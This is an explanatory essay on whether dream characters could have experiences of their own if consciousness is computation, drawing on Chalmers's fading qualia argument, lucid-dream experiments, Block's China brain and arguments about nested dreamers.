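# Could dream characters have experiences if consciousness is computation?

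## Dreams, dream characters and computational theories of consciousness

A dream character is a person or animal, other than the dreamer, that appears in a dream. Dream characters talk, argue and pursue their own activities, and the dreamer often cannot predict what they will do, even though the dreamer's own brain produces them. Computational theories of consciousness explain experience in terms of the computations a brain carries out. On the strictest of these theories, carrying out the right computation is enough for experience. This raises the question of whether a dream character has experiences of its own if the sleeping brain computes what the character thinks and feels.

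Boswell's *Life of Johnson, Volume 4* reports that Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century critic and lexicographer, dreamed of a contest of wit with another person and felt mortified because his opponent was getting the better of him. Awake, Johnson said that if sleep had not weakened his judgement, he would have seen that the opponent's wit was "as much furnished by me" as his own. He was surely right, since only one brain was involved. But his remark is about where the words came from, and it leaves open whether anyone felt the pleasure of winning as Johnson felt the sting of losing.

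Anyone who thinks that computation suffices for experience needs a reason to deny that dream characters have experiences, and it isn't obvious what that reason would be. Most people would deny it without a second thought, and they may well be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) describes a case in which a blood-pressure cuff was tightened around a sleeper's leg, and the sleeper dreamed of seeing someone else's leg run over. Most people would also say that there was no injured person there to feel it.

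### Experience, subjects and the people in a dream

"Experience" here means phenomenal experience. A state is an experience if there is something it is like for someone to be in it. Tasting coffee is an experience in this sense, but filtering blood presumably isn't one for a liver. A subject is anything that has experiences of its own.

The word "conscious" has other uses. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Mind and Mechanism*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott begins by setting aside several, including being awake, paying attention and being able to report what one is doing. A person having a nightmare is unconscious in the sense of not being awake, but may still be terrified. The question about dream characters is whether they can have experiences such as that terror.

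Johnson's dream illustrates the remaining terms. The dreamer is the man asleep in bed, whose brain produces the whole scene. The dream ego is the figure from whose viewpoint he experiences it, in this case the Johnson who is losing the argument. The opponent is a dream character. Dreamers usually take the dream ego to be themselves, but people sometimes dream of being somebody else. Philosophers disagree about how to describe the relation between dreamer and dream ego even in the ordinary case. If Johnson had known at the time that he was dreaming, the dream would have been a lucid dream, a term that the Dutch psychiatrist Frederik van Eeden coined in 1913.

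### Three claims about computation

A computation is a passage from state to state according to a rule. Take a turnstile with two states, locked and open. A coin moves it from locked to open, a push moves it from open to locked, and nothing else makes any difference. If $s_t$ is the state at one moment and $x_t$ the input, the rule is a function that gives the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$$

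The function $f$ does not specify a material, so an engineer could build the same turnstile controller from gears or relays, or write it in software. A physical system implements the computation if its states go through these steps and would also have gone through the steps $f$ specifies for other inputs. A film of a turnstile shows locked, open and locked in the right order, but it does not implement the computation, because presenting a coin would not change which state the film shows next.

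Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives a version of this idea that is rich enough to describe brains. He specifies what he calls a functional organization by listing a number of components, the possible states of each, how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs from outside, and how outputs depend on those previous states. A physical system has that organization if one can divide it into parts whose causal relations match this description. The description of a human brain with neurons as the components would be enormous, but in principle a system of silicon chips could satisfy it too.

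People conflate at least three claims about minds and computation, two of which give no reason to think that dream characters have experiences.

The weakest claim is that one can describe a mind computationally. This is a claim about description, and descriptions come cheap. Meteorologists describe storms with equations and step through them on a computer, and nobody infers that a storm is a computation, let alone that it feels anything. McDermott makes a similar observation about the leech. We can model its nervous system perfectly well as a kind of computation, he writes, and when we look at it that way we seem to "see the absence of experience". (He draws a moral that dualists will not like. Nothing we know of in human brains looks different in kind from what goes on in the leech, so the explanation of human experience will probably have to make do with the same sort of machinery.)

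A stronger claim is that thinking is computation. On this view, anything running the right program would really be adding, remembering or planning. Someone can accept this and still doubt that running a program is enough for experience. McDermott concedes that it seems, at first, logically possible for a computer to make every sensory discrimination a person makes and experience nothing. He goes on to argue against that intuition, and he needs a separate argument because the claim about thinking doesn't by itself establish that the computer has experiences.

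Strict computationalism is the claim that implementing the right computation is enough for experience, whatever it runs on and wherever it runs. If computation only describes what brains do, or only explains thinking, then a brain could compute Johnson's opponent, and the opponent could even think in some thin sense, without experiencing anything. A strict computationalist who says the opponent experiences nothing has to defend that claim.

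Strict computationalists disagree about what "the right computation" is. McDermott illustrates his own proposal with a robot that searches a burning building for a baby. The robot chooses its actions using a model of the world that includes a symbol for the robot itself. As the room heats up, signals from its temperature sensors repeatedly make it reconsider whether to stay. It classifies the heat as something to flee and has no further reason for doing so, since a chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. At that point, McDermott argues, the robot's perception of the fire has something like a felt unpleasantness. He expects many readers to balk at this, and warns that a computational explanation of consciousness will inevitably sound like explaining it away.

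### Why people hold strict computationalism

One motive for computational theories of consciousness is multiple realisability, the idea that creatures with very different physical make-up can share a type of mental state. An octopus and a human have very different nervous systems, but it would be rash to conclude from anatomy alone that only one of them can feel pain. If both can feel pain despite differences in materials and wiring, then what they share is presumably a more abstract pattern of causes and effects, and computations are patterns of that kind. This suggests that organization is important for consciousness but does not show that it is sufficient.

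Chalmers tries to close that gap with a thought experiment about replacing neurons. Suppose a silicon copy of a person, with exactly the same functional organization, would have no experiences. Now replace the person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same local jobs, until only chips remain. The organization never changes, so neither does anything the person says or is disposed to do. But by assumption the experiences are gone by the end, so they must either vanish all at once or fade. If they vanish at a single step, swapping one neuron back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off. If they fade, someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would exclaim over the bright red uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing a tepid pink, and complain about a noise he experiences only as a distant rumble. Joe would be rational and free of any malfunction,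 yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the silicon copy would have the same experiences as the original person. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance.

Chalmers says that the argument is not a proof. Opponents can accept Joe, or the sudden switch, though this makes their view less plausible. They can also appeal to intuitions of their own. The philosopher Ned Block said that the population of China, suitably organized, could realize the functional organization of a brain, and John Searle said the same of water pipes. Both found it absurd that such things should have experiences. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should have them, "and yet it happens". That seems a fair reply to an appeal to intuition, but it favors neither side, so the argument again depends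 entirely on how implausible Joe is.

This argument carries over to dreams only partly. Chalmers's principle applies to a whole system that matches a conscious being at a grain fine enough to determine all its behavioural dispositions, and that is in a corresponding state at the time. He adds the condition about states because otherwise his sleeping twin would count as sharing his organization without sharing his experiences. A dream character is not a neuron-for-neuron copy of anyone. A person could therefore accept the whole replacement argument and still deny that a sleeping brain's model of a stranger has enough organization for experience. The argument is also not about where a computation runs. Strict computationalism adds that the right computation produces experience wherever it runs, including inside someone else's head, and that claim needs separate support.

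The dispute over whether silicon systems could be conscious, however, hardly matters here. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that organizational invariance could hold even if no system made of anything but neurons and similar cells could be conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from taking on the required organization. This limits what the principle implies for machines, but not what it implies for Johnson's opponent, who was implemented in neurons. Someone who thinks that experience requires living brain tissue therefore needs another reason to dismiss dream characters.

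### Whether anyone experiences a dream

All of this assumes that the dreamer has experiences during the dream. Two well-known philosophers doubted that, and if they were right, there would be little reason to ask whether dream characters have experiences.

Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that being sound asleep logically excludes being in any state of consciousness. In his view, when people say after waking that they were frightened in a dream, this no more implies that they felt fear while asleep than dreaming of climbing a mountain implies that they climbed one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes his analysis as in the spirit of logical behaviourism, which aimed to get rid of mental concepts referring to inner, subjective phenomena. Critics answered that he had at most described how we use a word. Thomas Nagel argued, in a reply cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia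 of Philosophy, that even if Malcolm were right about the word "experience", it would not follow that nothing goes on in our minds while we dream.

Daniel Dennett raised a doubt in the 1970s that is harder to answer. He suggested that the brain may insert a finished dream into memory at the moment of waking, like a prerecorded cassette. People would then have the experience of remembering a dream without having experienced the dream itself. In 1861, the French scholar Alfred Maury had described a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his own execution at the guillotine. He woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. If he dreamed the story before the headboard fell, it is hard to explain how the story could have been leading up to the accident. Dennett argued that dream reports cannot settle whether dreams are experienced, since the sleeper would wake with the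 same story either way.

Evidence from sleep could settle, or help settle, whether dreams are experienced during sleep or inserted into memory on waking. Most of it comes from REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, in which brain activity resembles that of waking and the muscles lose nearly all their tone. People woken from REM sleep report dreams about 82% of the time, against 43% for other sleep, according to figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Patients with REM-sleep behaviour disorder keep their muscle tone and run or fight in bed, and their later reports often match what they did. Lucid dreamers, whose eyes can still move, can mark the beginning and end of a dreamed action with agreed eye signals. Some of these actions take slightly longer than they do in waking life, whereas a recording inserted on waking would take no time during sleep.

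Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, asked sleeping people questions. Four laboratories, in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands, tested 36 participants. Before going to sleep, the participants practised receiving questions and answering with eye movements or small contractions of the face muscles, but they did not know which questions they would be asked. In one session, a 19-year-old American who had had only two lucid dreams before signalled during a nap that he was dreaming. The experimenters asked him for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes left and right twice, and he gave the same answer when they repeated the problem.

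The teams made 158 attempts during lucid dreams that the dreamers had signalled, and six people gave a total of 29 correct answers. Five answers were wrong, some responses were ambiguous, and about 60% of the attempts got no response. Chance is a poor explanation for the correct answers, because the arithmetic problems had at least four possible answers, so guessing should have produced over three times as many wrong answers as right ones. Three sleep scorers who did not know when the questions came agreed unanimously that the sleeper was in REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct answers. There is still some minor doubt about the state some participants were in, since the American's account afterwards fitted a lucid dream, sleep paralysis, or some combination of the two.

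The result counts heavily against the cassette theory as a theory of these dreams. Someone understood a new question, worked out the answer and sent it while asleep, and after waking often remembered hearing the question in the dream, sometimes as if it came over a radio. A stubborn defender of the theory could say that the sleeping brain did the sum without experience and then recorded a story about it. Strictly speaking, a correct answer is evidence of thinking, and we infer the experience. But we make the same inference about people who are awake, and it is not clear why it should be worse here. (Memory did slip. A German participant who correctly answered 4 minus 0 was sure afterwards that the problem had been 4 plus 0, which is a reason to value answers given during the dream over reports given later.)

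Konkoly and colleagues got only one correct answer in 379 attempts with dreamers who showed no sign of lucidity, either during sleep or in later reports. The lack of answers is weak evidence, because a dreamer who believes the dream is real has little reason to send eye signals to a laboratory, and a sleeping brain may block the question altogether. In one suggestive exception, a German participant solved 5 minus 2 during REM sleep and later described lying in the sleep laboratory, knowing that the task was to solve problems, without realising that this was a dream. Konkoly and colleagues also note that dreamers can slip out of lucidity and back within a dream. It would be strange if their experiences stopped each time they forgot that they were dreaming.

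Other work on lucid dreams supports the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Baird, LaBerge and Tononi (2021) for lucid dreamers who responded to sound cues in real time. Contemporary philosophers mostly accept that dreams are experiences, and the experiments, sleep physiology and acted-out dreams are good reasons to do so. But this is evidence about the dreamer's experiences. Konkoly and colleagues questioned the person asleep in the laboratory, who gave every answer with their eyes or face. A dream character has no muscles of its own to signal with, so the lack of signals from dream characters in these experiments isn't evidence for or against their having experiences.

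## The argument from dream characters, its dilemma and its regress

A dream character cannot signal to a laboratory, so the case for thinking that it has experiences has to come from an argument. The argument has four premises:

1. Implementing a computation of the right kind is enough for experience (the sufficiency premise).
2. The dreaming brain generates its characters by modelling their beliefs, feelings and aims (the modelling premise).
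3. Modelling a character in that way implements a computation of the right kind (the implementation premise).
4. A computation of the right kind still yields a subject when it runs inside another subject (the nesting premise).

The conclusion is that dream characters have experiences of their own.

The sufficiency premise comes from strict computationalism, and the idea behind it has a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 called reasoning "nothing but reckoning" and thought that various kinds of physical systems could reason, sense and imagine. But Hobbes was writing about thinking rather than experience, which is the subject of the premise.

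The modelling premise is about how brains make dreams. Johnson's opponent had to answer what Johnson had just said, and one obvious way for a brain to produce such retorts is to keep track of what the opponent believes and wants. At least one computational theory describes dreaming in a similar way. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) describes a theoretical Conscious Turing Machine, whose Dream Creator can build dreams using the machine's systems for prediction. The machine is conscious while it dreams and can experience events vividly. If human brains work like this, and if much of what they predict by day is other people, it would be natural for them to use the same models of people in dreams.

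The implementation premise is the least obvious of the four. Modelling a storm does not produce one, so we need a further reason to think that a brain carries out the computation experience depends on just by modelling a mind.

Suppose that all four premises are true. Johnson's brain models his opponent's beliefs, feelings and aims, so it implements a computation of the right kind, which is enough for experience. That experience cannot belong only to Johnson, because the nesting premise implies that the computation yields a second subject, the opponent, with experiences of its own, even though it runs inside Johnson. The argument is therefore valid, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

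Although strict computationalism already includes the nesting premise, the premise is worth listing separately because someone could think that the right computation suffices for experience in a free-standing brain or machine but not as part of somebody else's mental life.

The conclusion also doesn't imply that characters feel what they appear to feel. A character who screams might be experiencing terror, something much fainter, or something waking people have no word for. And it doesn't cover every figure in a dream, since a brain doesn't need to model the beliefs of a face in a crowd.

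### The strong conclusion and the weak one

The strong conclusion is that some characters in actual human dreams have experiences. The weak conclusion is that characters in some possible dreamer's dreams would have experiences, even if no characters in human dreams do.

The strong conclusion needs all four premises, and the modelling and implementation premises must be true of human brains, so evidence about dreams could refute it. *Killing Dream People!* (2024), a blog essay from Notes from the Wired, argues that the best reason to doubt that dream people are conscious is that dreams have a much lower "resolution" than waking life, like a video game on a low setting. A dream character may have hardly any of the particular voice, clothes and mannerisms of a person met in waking life. If the brain's model of the character is equally crude, the implementation premise is probably false for human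 dreams, and the strong conclusion loses its support.

None of this affects the weak conclusion. The argument for it keeps the sufficiency and nesting premises but replaces the other two with the claim that there could be a dreamer whose brain models a character thoroughly enough to implement the right computation. For example, a creature could have a brain with a thousand times the capacity of ours. While asleep, it could devote a hundredth of that capacity to one character, using a model that reproduces a human brain neuron by neuron. A strict computationalist thinks human brains implement the right computation. Human brains are finite, so it is hard to see what would prevent a larger brain from implementing the same computation in one of its parts.

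The essay *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* describes a waking version of this case. Suppose a drug expanded your memory so much that you could work through, in your head, every step of an algorithm that simulates a human being molecule by molecule. According to the essay, the simulated human would have experiences, and you wouldn't feel them. The case is similar to Searle's example of a man who memorises the rules of the Chinese Room. Someone who finds this absurd can't reject it by citing research on how sketchy ordinary dreams are, because the case stipulates a simulation detailed down to the molecule.

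A strict computationalist can probably accept the weak conclusion, since it concerns creatures nobody has encountered. The strong conclusion is harder to accept because it would mean that new conscious subjects come into existence every night as people dream, which may have moral consequences.

### Where the objection has appeared

It is unclear who first raised dream characters as a problem for computational theories. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify fourteen prominent challenges to consciousness in digital systems, many of which also challenge the view that computational organization determines consciousness. None concerns dream characters, although they do not present the list as complete. The objection appears in essays and on blogs, usually within a discussion of another topic.

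John Abramson states the argument most clearly, in a comment on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argued in 2003 that we should take seriously the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. Lane reproduces Abramson's comment in full in *The Dream Avatars*. Bostrom assumes both that a powerful enough computer running a suitable program would be conscious and that people simulated in fine enough detail would be conscious. Abramson thinks these assumptions conflict. He argues that if the computer is like a brain, the consciousness belongs to the computer and not to elements of its program. He points out that materialists do not suppose that the other people in a person's dreams are conscious.

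Abramson assumes that dream characters have no experiences and infers that simulated people would have none either. In effect he rejects the nesting premise, or something close to it. But his only support is that materialists do not believe in conscious dream characters, and the worry is that they may be inconsistent in this. He needs a reason why all the experience should belong to the host.

Lane replies that the host need not be conscious, since the Earth contains conscious creatures without being conscious and a computer could do the same. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* allows for something similar, agents whose consciousness is confined to a simulated environment, though it says nobody knows how they could acquire it. Lane's reply is a good answer to Abramson about computers, but it does not apply to dreams, because the dreamer is conscious and all the experience might be the dreamer's.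 Lane still seems drawn to the question. When his sons told him that dream characters are like the non-player characters in a video game, he was not entirely satisfied.

Notes from the Wired argues for the modelling and implementation premises together. Brains constantly predict what will happen next, and other people are among the hardest things to predict. The best possible model of a person would be a full simulation of that person's consciousness, so evolution would favour brains that simulate consciousness, and dreams would be a good place to practise. The blog itself warns against leaning on evolutionary arguments. Evolution tends to produce models that are good enough for the energy they use rather than the best possible ones, and a fairly crude model may be good enough to tell when somebody is about to hit you.

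*Mental Models Of People Can Be People* draws on its author's past fiction writing. The author tracked a character's emotions and beliefs, then let "mysterious processes" decide what the character did. These models contained analogues of emotions and beliefs, a little sensory detail, and a train of thought that skipped the time between scenes and sometimes restarted a scene. The essay looks for something that people have and such models lack. Missing senses don't seem to matter, because a human deprived of every sense and fed abstract information would still be a person. Skipped time doesn't seem to matter either, because a simulated human whose computer sometimes jumped ahead would still be a person.

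This reasonably shifts the burden of proof, but it considers the differences one kind at a time. A person can lack sight, or lose all memory of an afternoon, and remain a person because so much else is intact. It doesn't follow that something could lack most of this at once and still be a subject. Calling what the author keeps track of an "analogue" of sadness also leaves open whether it is a working emotional state or little more than a note that the character is sad, which the implementation premise is supposed to settle.

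Chalmers is more cautious about fiction. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he suggests that an author's mind usually contains something like a script that builds toward an outcome. For some authors, though, writing a novel may unfold as "a full-scale interactive simulation", and the events could then have at least the limited, mind-dependent reality of events in a dream. This claim is about whether the events are real in some sense, and a storm in a dream could be real in that sense without having experiences.

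### The dilemma

A strict computationalist therefore has to either accept that dream characters have experiences or reject a premise for a reason that would also apply to other cases. The conclusion is so hard to believe that it may be sensible to bet that some premise is false. But we could make that bet without knowing which premise is false, and a theory of consciousness should allow us to identify it.

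Rejecting the sufficiency premise means giving up strict computationalism. Someone who rejects the modelling premise has to explain how the brain produces convincing conversation without keeping track of what the speakers think, perhaps as a screenwriter's notes can supply a witty line for a part with no personality behind it. Someone who rejects the implementation premise has to explain which computations are of the right kind and why models of characters fall short, without setting the standard so high that infants or muddled dreamers also fail it. Someone who rejects the nesting premise has to accept that the same computation would produce a subject when it ran on its own but not when it ran inside a head. Computational theories define mental states by what leads to what, so it isn't obvious why location would matter.

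There are fewer ways to resist the weak conclusion, because facts about human dreams don't affect it. A critic has to reject the sufficiency premise or the nesting premise, or argue that no possible dreamer could model a character well enough.

Many people first respond that dream characters are only simulated. For a strict computationalist, this response is either inconsistent or incomplete. If it means that a character lacks experiences because it exists only as a computation running on something else, then a human brain simulated on a computer would lack them too, yet the strict computationalist believes that such a brain could have experiences. *Consciousness* (2014), which defends the rival integrated information theory, considers a computer that simulates the relevant part of a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal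 roles, would have to call the computer conscious because it replicates all the relevant interactions. According to integrated information theory, it would not be conscious, just as a simulated star does not bend the space around the computer. Supporters of that theory can therefore consistently object that dream characters are only simulated.

Searle rejects the sufficiency premise. He objected that a device reproducing the formal pattern of a brain's neuron firings would simulate "the wrong things about the brain" and leave out its causal powers. *Against Neural Chauvinism* (Cuda, 1985) argues against him. Whoever is right, a computationalist can't use Searle's objection against dream characters and then drop it for machines. *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) makes a related demand for even-handedness. It defends the "goose-gander thesis", that the supposed disparity between humans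 and machines over qualitative experience is specious. A consistent strict computationalist would have to apply the same standard to dream characters, and ask whether each reason for dismissing them is also a reason to dismiss a simulated brain.

Chalmers gives a small example of how easy it is to set this question aside. He imagines a machine that gives people a pleasant life by scanning their brains and running millions of simulations of how they would react to different environments, until it finds one in which everything goes as they wish. In a parenthesis he proposes to "conveniently ignore" whether the simulations would be conscious. Ignoring this is harmless in his discussion of free will, but a strict computationalist counting conscious subjects would have to include the simulations.

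"Only simulated" can also mean that the brain represents the character without implementing a mind. In that sense it is a good reply, but it rejects the implementation premise and still needs support. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes the general point that a simulation is not automatically an instance of what it simulates, but can be one if it realizes the right causal organization.

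Characters in novels show why the difference matters. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) argues that, on the view of consciousness it is testing, androids simulated entirely inside a virtual reality would have experiences as real as ours. It adds that we don't usually think a book's characters experience the plot when somebody reads or writes the book. A computationalist can easily agree about the printed book, because its text is fixed, like the film of a turnstile, and nothing the reader does will change what happens on the next page. Writing is different, because a novelist who asks what a character would do if the letter never arrived gets the answer from something that responds to new inputs, and a dreaming brain may respond to new inputs too.

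Another way to exclude dream characters is to require physical inputs and outputs. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists have typically wanted to describe a mind's inputs and outputs in physical language. On such a view, pain might be the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes wincing and withdrawal. A dream character has no physical body to be damaged or to wince. This exclusion would be principled because it would apply to anything without physical inputs and outputs, including a simulated brain in a simulated world. But for the same reason, it replaces strict computationalism with a narrower theory. The requirement also needs careful wording, because the dreamer is largely cut off from the senses and muscles too. Presumably the functionalist would say that the dreamer's states would have their usual causes and effects if the dreamer woke up,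 but that a character has no body of its own that could wake up.

### Bartlett's dilemma and Block's Chinese nation

The philosopher Gary Bartlett set out a different dilemma in his 2012 paper *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience: Between a Rock and a Hard Place*. It concerns the requirement that a system implementing a computation would also have gone through the right steps for other inputs. Without some such requirement, rocks would have experiences, because a rock's molecules pass through so many states that, with enough ingenuity, one can label those states to match the steps of any computation, including whichever one suffices for experience.

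The requirement rules out the rocks but creates another difficulty. Suppose two brains go through exactly the same activity for one minute. The first has a toothache. The second has a clamp on some neurons that happen not to fire during that minute. The clamp changes nothing that happens, but it changes what would have happened with other inputs, so the two brains don't implement the same computation. It seems to follow that an idle clamp could take away a toothache, yet most people think that what someone feels during a minute depends on what goes on in them during that minute. Tim Maudlin raised this kind of difficulty in 1989. Colin Klein later proposed a way out for computationalists, and Bartlett argued that it fails. One of the fourteen challenges listed by Campero and colleagues is that computation depends on what would have happened and consciousness does not.

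Bartlett's dilemma is more general than the one about dreams, because it is about what it takes to compute anything. The argument from dream characters assumes that we can say when a system implements a computation. Its question is whether a theory built on that notion implies too many subjects.

The two dilemmas interact in a way that is awkward for the computationalist. With a lax standard of implementation, the implementation premise is trivially true, since a dreaming brain implements every computation, as does any ordinary object. With a demanding standard, the computationalist can argue that the brain's model of a character does not implement a mind because it would not have responded properly to other inputs. That may be the most promising way to resist the strong conclusion, but it depends on the same requirement about other inputs that, according to Bartlett, brings computational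 theories into conflict with what we believe about toothaches.

Computationalists are used to accepting odd results, and the best-known comes from Block. In *The China Brain*, he describes a body that looks like yours from the outside but has a hollow head. Neurons from the sense organs light up a bank of lamps, and a set of buttons operates the neurons for movement. Inside sits a group of little men, each with a very simple task, and together they do what your brain does. In the Chinese nation case, a billion people take over the work of the little men, using two-way radios to communicate with one another and with the body. Block's charge is that functionalism is guilty of "liberalism", by which he means that it attributes minds to systems that lack them. (He thinks that theories identifying mental states with brain states are prone to the opposite fault, chauvinism.)

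Many computationalists answer that the nation would have experiences and that our surprise at this is no evidence against it. If they can accept that a nation is conscious, it might seem that they could easily accept that Johnson's opponent is too. This has some force, because in both cases the theory implies a set of subjects beyond those common sense recognizes. It would be odd to trust common sense about the opponent after dismissing it about the nation.

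But the cases differ in three important ways. First, Block stipulates that the nation has the functional organization of a brain, so his example tests whether such organization suffices for experience. Whether a dreaming brain gives its characters a similar organization is a factual question. Second, the disputed subject in Block's example is a whole made up of ordinary subjects, whereas in a dream it is part of an ordinary subject. A computationalist could accept that the nation is conscious because there is no other candidate for the subject of its experiences as a whole, and still hesitate to say the same of the opponent, since Johnson might already be having the opponent's supposed experiences. Third, people dream every night, whereas Block's nation is imaginary, and strange consequences are easier to accept in cases that will never come up.

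### Characters who dream of other characters

If a dream character can be a subject with a mind like ours, it could presumably fall asleep and dream. The characters in that dream could also be subjects and have dreams of their own, so the argument appears to lead to an endless series of dreamers within one sleeping person.

The premises do not force this regress. The modelling premise is about the dreamer's brain, and for the regress to follow, it would also have to be true of the character. A character can host a further subject only if the computation that makes it up includes the machinery for dreaming, that machinery runs, and it models someone in enough detail. A brain could easily generate a character who says "I had a strange dream last night" without generating the dream.

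Even if every character did dream, a finite brain would put an end to the series. Let $M$ be the amount of information that the dreamer's brain can hold at one moment, and let $m$ be the least that any subject needs. A character exists in the activity of part of its host, so it cannot hold more than its host does. Suppose that at each level a character holds at most a fraction $f$ of what its host holds, where $f$ is less than 1. A character $n$ levels below the dreamer then holds at most $f^n M$, and it can be a subject only if

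$$f^n M \ge m, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \le \frac{\log (M/m)}{\log (1/f)}.$$

Suppose a subject needs at least a thousandth of the dreamer's memory capacity. If each character gets at most a tenth of its host's capacity, there is room for at most three levels below the dreamer, because a third-level character gets at most a thousandth. If each character gets half, there is room for nine levels, because halving nine times leaves about a five-hundredth and halving a tenth time leaves slightly less than a thousandth.

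These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how to measure $m$, and the number of levels depends heavily on it. If a subject needs a tenth of the dreamer's memory, the same two fractions allow one level and three levels respectively. If a subject needs a fifth and a character can have only a tenth, there are no levels, and Johnson was the only subject in his dream. In that case the implementation premise is false for dreamers like us, because our dream characters can't have enough memory to be subjects.

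A host usually needs several steps of its own to carry out one step for a character, so each level tends to run slower than the one above. If each level ran a hundred times slower, a character three levels down would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to get through one second of its own life, and a twenty-minute dream would give it roughly a thousandth of a second. This severely limits how much could happen to such a character in one night, but not how many levels the series can have, because a computation is defined by which state follows which, not by how long each step takes. Someone could object that experience has to keep pace with physical time. Campero and colleagues list that idea among the challenges to digital consciousness, and they note that making timing matter violates at least the letter of computational functionalism.

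Sharing is a more serious complication, because the calculation assumes that a character gets only a limited portion of its host. A brain might run a character on nearly all of its own machinery, using the same circuits for the character's fear as for the dreamer's. As $f$ approaches 1, the number of levels allowed becomes very large. With $f$ at 0.99 and the thousandth from before, it is 687.

It is then unclear what we are counting. A commenter on *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* reports that imagining a character means temporarily being that character, with only one stream of consciousness. The commenter compares this to a robot that can run only one personality at a time and carries ten more on drives in its backpack, and is inclined to call this one person rather than eleven. That seems right about stored personalities. A dream is less clear, because Johnson and his opponent argue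 with each other and neither is in storage. Still, if the opponent's states were almost all Johnson's own states under another description, we would need a good reason to count two subjects, let alone 687.

If there really were several levels, many characters might have experiences in one night, but this would not be a logical problem. Each character depends on its host, and the series starts with a dreamer whose experience doesn't depend on anyone further down. Similarly, a family line could continue forever without making it any harder to explain how the great-grandmother was born.

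### The inner spectator

Philosophers worry more about another regress, which arises when we explain someone's experience by appealing to a homunculus, a little person inside the head. Suppose we say that Johnson saw his opponent because his brain put up a picture and an inner spectator looked at it. Dreams make this explanation tempting because they can seem like films shown to one viewer. But we still have to explain how the spectator sees the picture. If we say there is a second spectator inside the first, looking at a second picture, we have to explain how that spectator sees, and so on.

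This regress is vicious because each step puts off the explanation it was supposed to provide. We wanted to know what seeing consists in, and the answer at every step is that somebody else does it. Even an infinite brain with room for infinitely many spectators would not solve this. When dream characters themselves dream, by contrast, strict computationalism has already explained the original dreamer's experience as fully as it can before we ask whether anyone further down has experiences.

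Computationalism would run into the homunculus regress if its "right computation" included a component whose job was to experience the results. Engineers often describe computer programs as if they contained little agents, with one part that recognises faces and another that decides what to do. Daniel Dennett replied in the 1970s that these agents are harmless as long as each is less intelligent than the system whose abilities it helps to explain. We can break the face-recogniser down into simpler parts that detect edges and compare shapes, and break those down in turn, until we reach parts that only answer yes or no, which a switch can do without a little person inside it. William Lycan developed the same idea in the 1980s into a theory in which a mind resembles a large organization, with departments inside departments and only mechanical work at the bottom.

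The reply works well for intelligence, because a task that takes intelligence can be divided into tasks that take less. It is less clear that the reply works for experience. A clerk who can only say yes or no isn't very clever, but being bad at a task is not the same as having less experience. Block's hollow-headed robot illustrates the difficulty. The little men inside it have experiences, but the explanation depends only on the simple jobs they do, and would be the same if switches did them. So there is no regress. A critic can accept this and still doubt that so many simple jobs would together produce a toothache. That doubt concerns the sufficiency premise, and it applies to Johnson just as much as to the man who beat him in the argument.

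## How much of a mind dream characters show

Dream research bears most directly on the modelling premise. If Johnson's brain modelled his opponent's beliefs, feelings and aims, the opponent should have argued from his own beliefs, noticed only what he could see from where he stood, and kept to his aims when Johnson said something unexpected. Alternatively, the brain may produce words and gestures that suit the scene without modelling a mind behind them. Such an opponent could be fluent and funny, but he should do worse when asked for more than a witty reply.

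Lucid dreamers are in a position to ask, because they can often remember a task that a researcher gave them while they were awake.

### What dreamers think their characters feel

Even without lucidity, people treat the characters in most of their dreams as having minds. Kahn and Hobson (2005), in *Theory of Mind in Dreaming*, asked 35 people on a Harvard extension course to write down their dreams for two weeks and list everyone who appeared. The 320 reports contained 1,205 characters. In 264 reports (82.5%), the dreamer thought at least one character had some feeling about the dreamer. In a second study, 24 college students picked out 543 moments in their dreams when they had been thinking. They said they had been wondering about a character's thoughts or intentions about twice as often as they said they had not.

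The exact figures aren't very reliable, because the participants knew what the researchers wanted to find out and, as Kahn and Hobson concede, some may have reported feelings that arose only on waking. But the general finding is hard to doubt, and it fits the fact that brain regions that seem to support understanding what others think and feel, including the medial prefrontal cortex, are highly active in REM sleep.

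However, the finding is about what dreamers attribute to characters, while the modelling premise is about what produces the characters' behaviour. One participant noticed a stranger staring from a café table and "somehow" knew that the man wanted to have sex with them. When we are awake, we infer such things from how a person behaves. In a dream, the brain may supply the knowledge along with the figure, like a label. *Self-awareness and character identification in dreams* (2014) reports that dreamers recognise characters by their looks and behaviour, but also by a feeling of "knowing" who they are. If a brain can label a figure as an old friend without getting the face right, it can presumably label one as angry without working out what an angry person would do next.

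Theories of why we dream don't settle how much of a mind dream characters have. Kahn and Hobson speculate that dreams prepare us for social encounters, which would give the brain a reason to model people carefully. *Are dreams social simulations?* (Domhoff and Schneider, 2018) compares that sort of theory with the view that dreaming is an intensified form of mind-wandering that enacts the dreamer's conceptions and personal concerns. To enact my conception of my boss, my brain may need only what I think of him, which could be very little.

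### Setting tasks for dream characters

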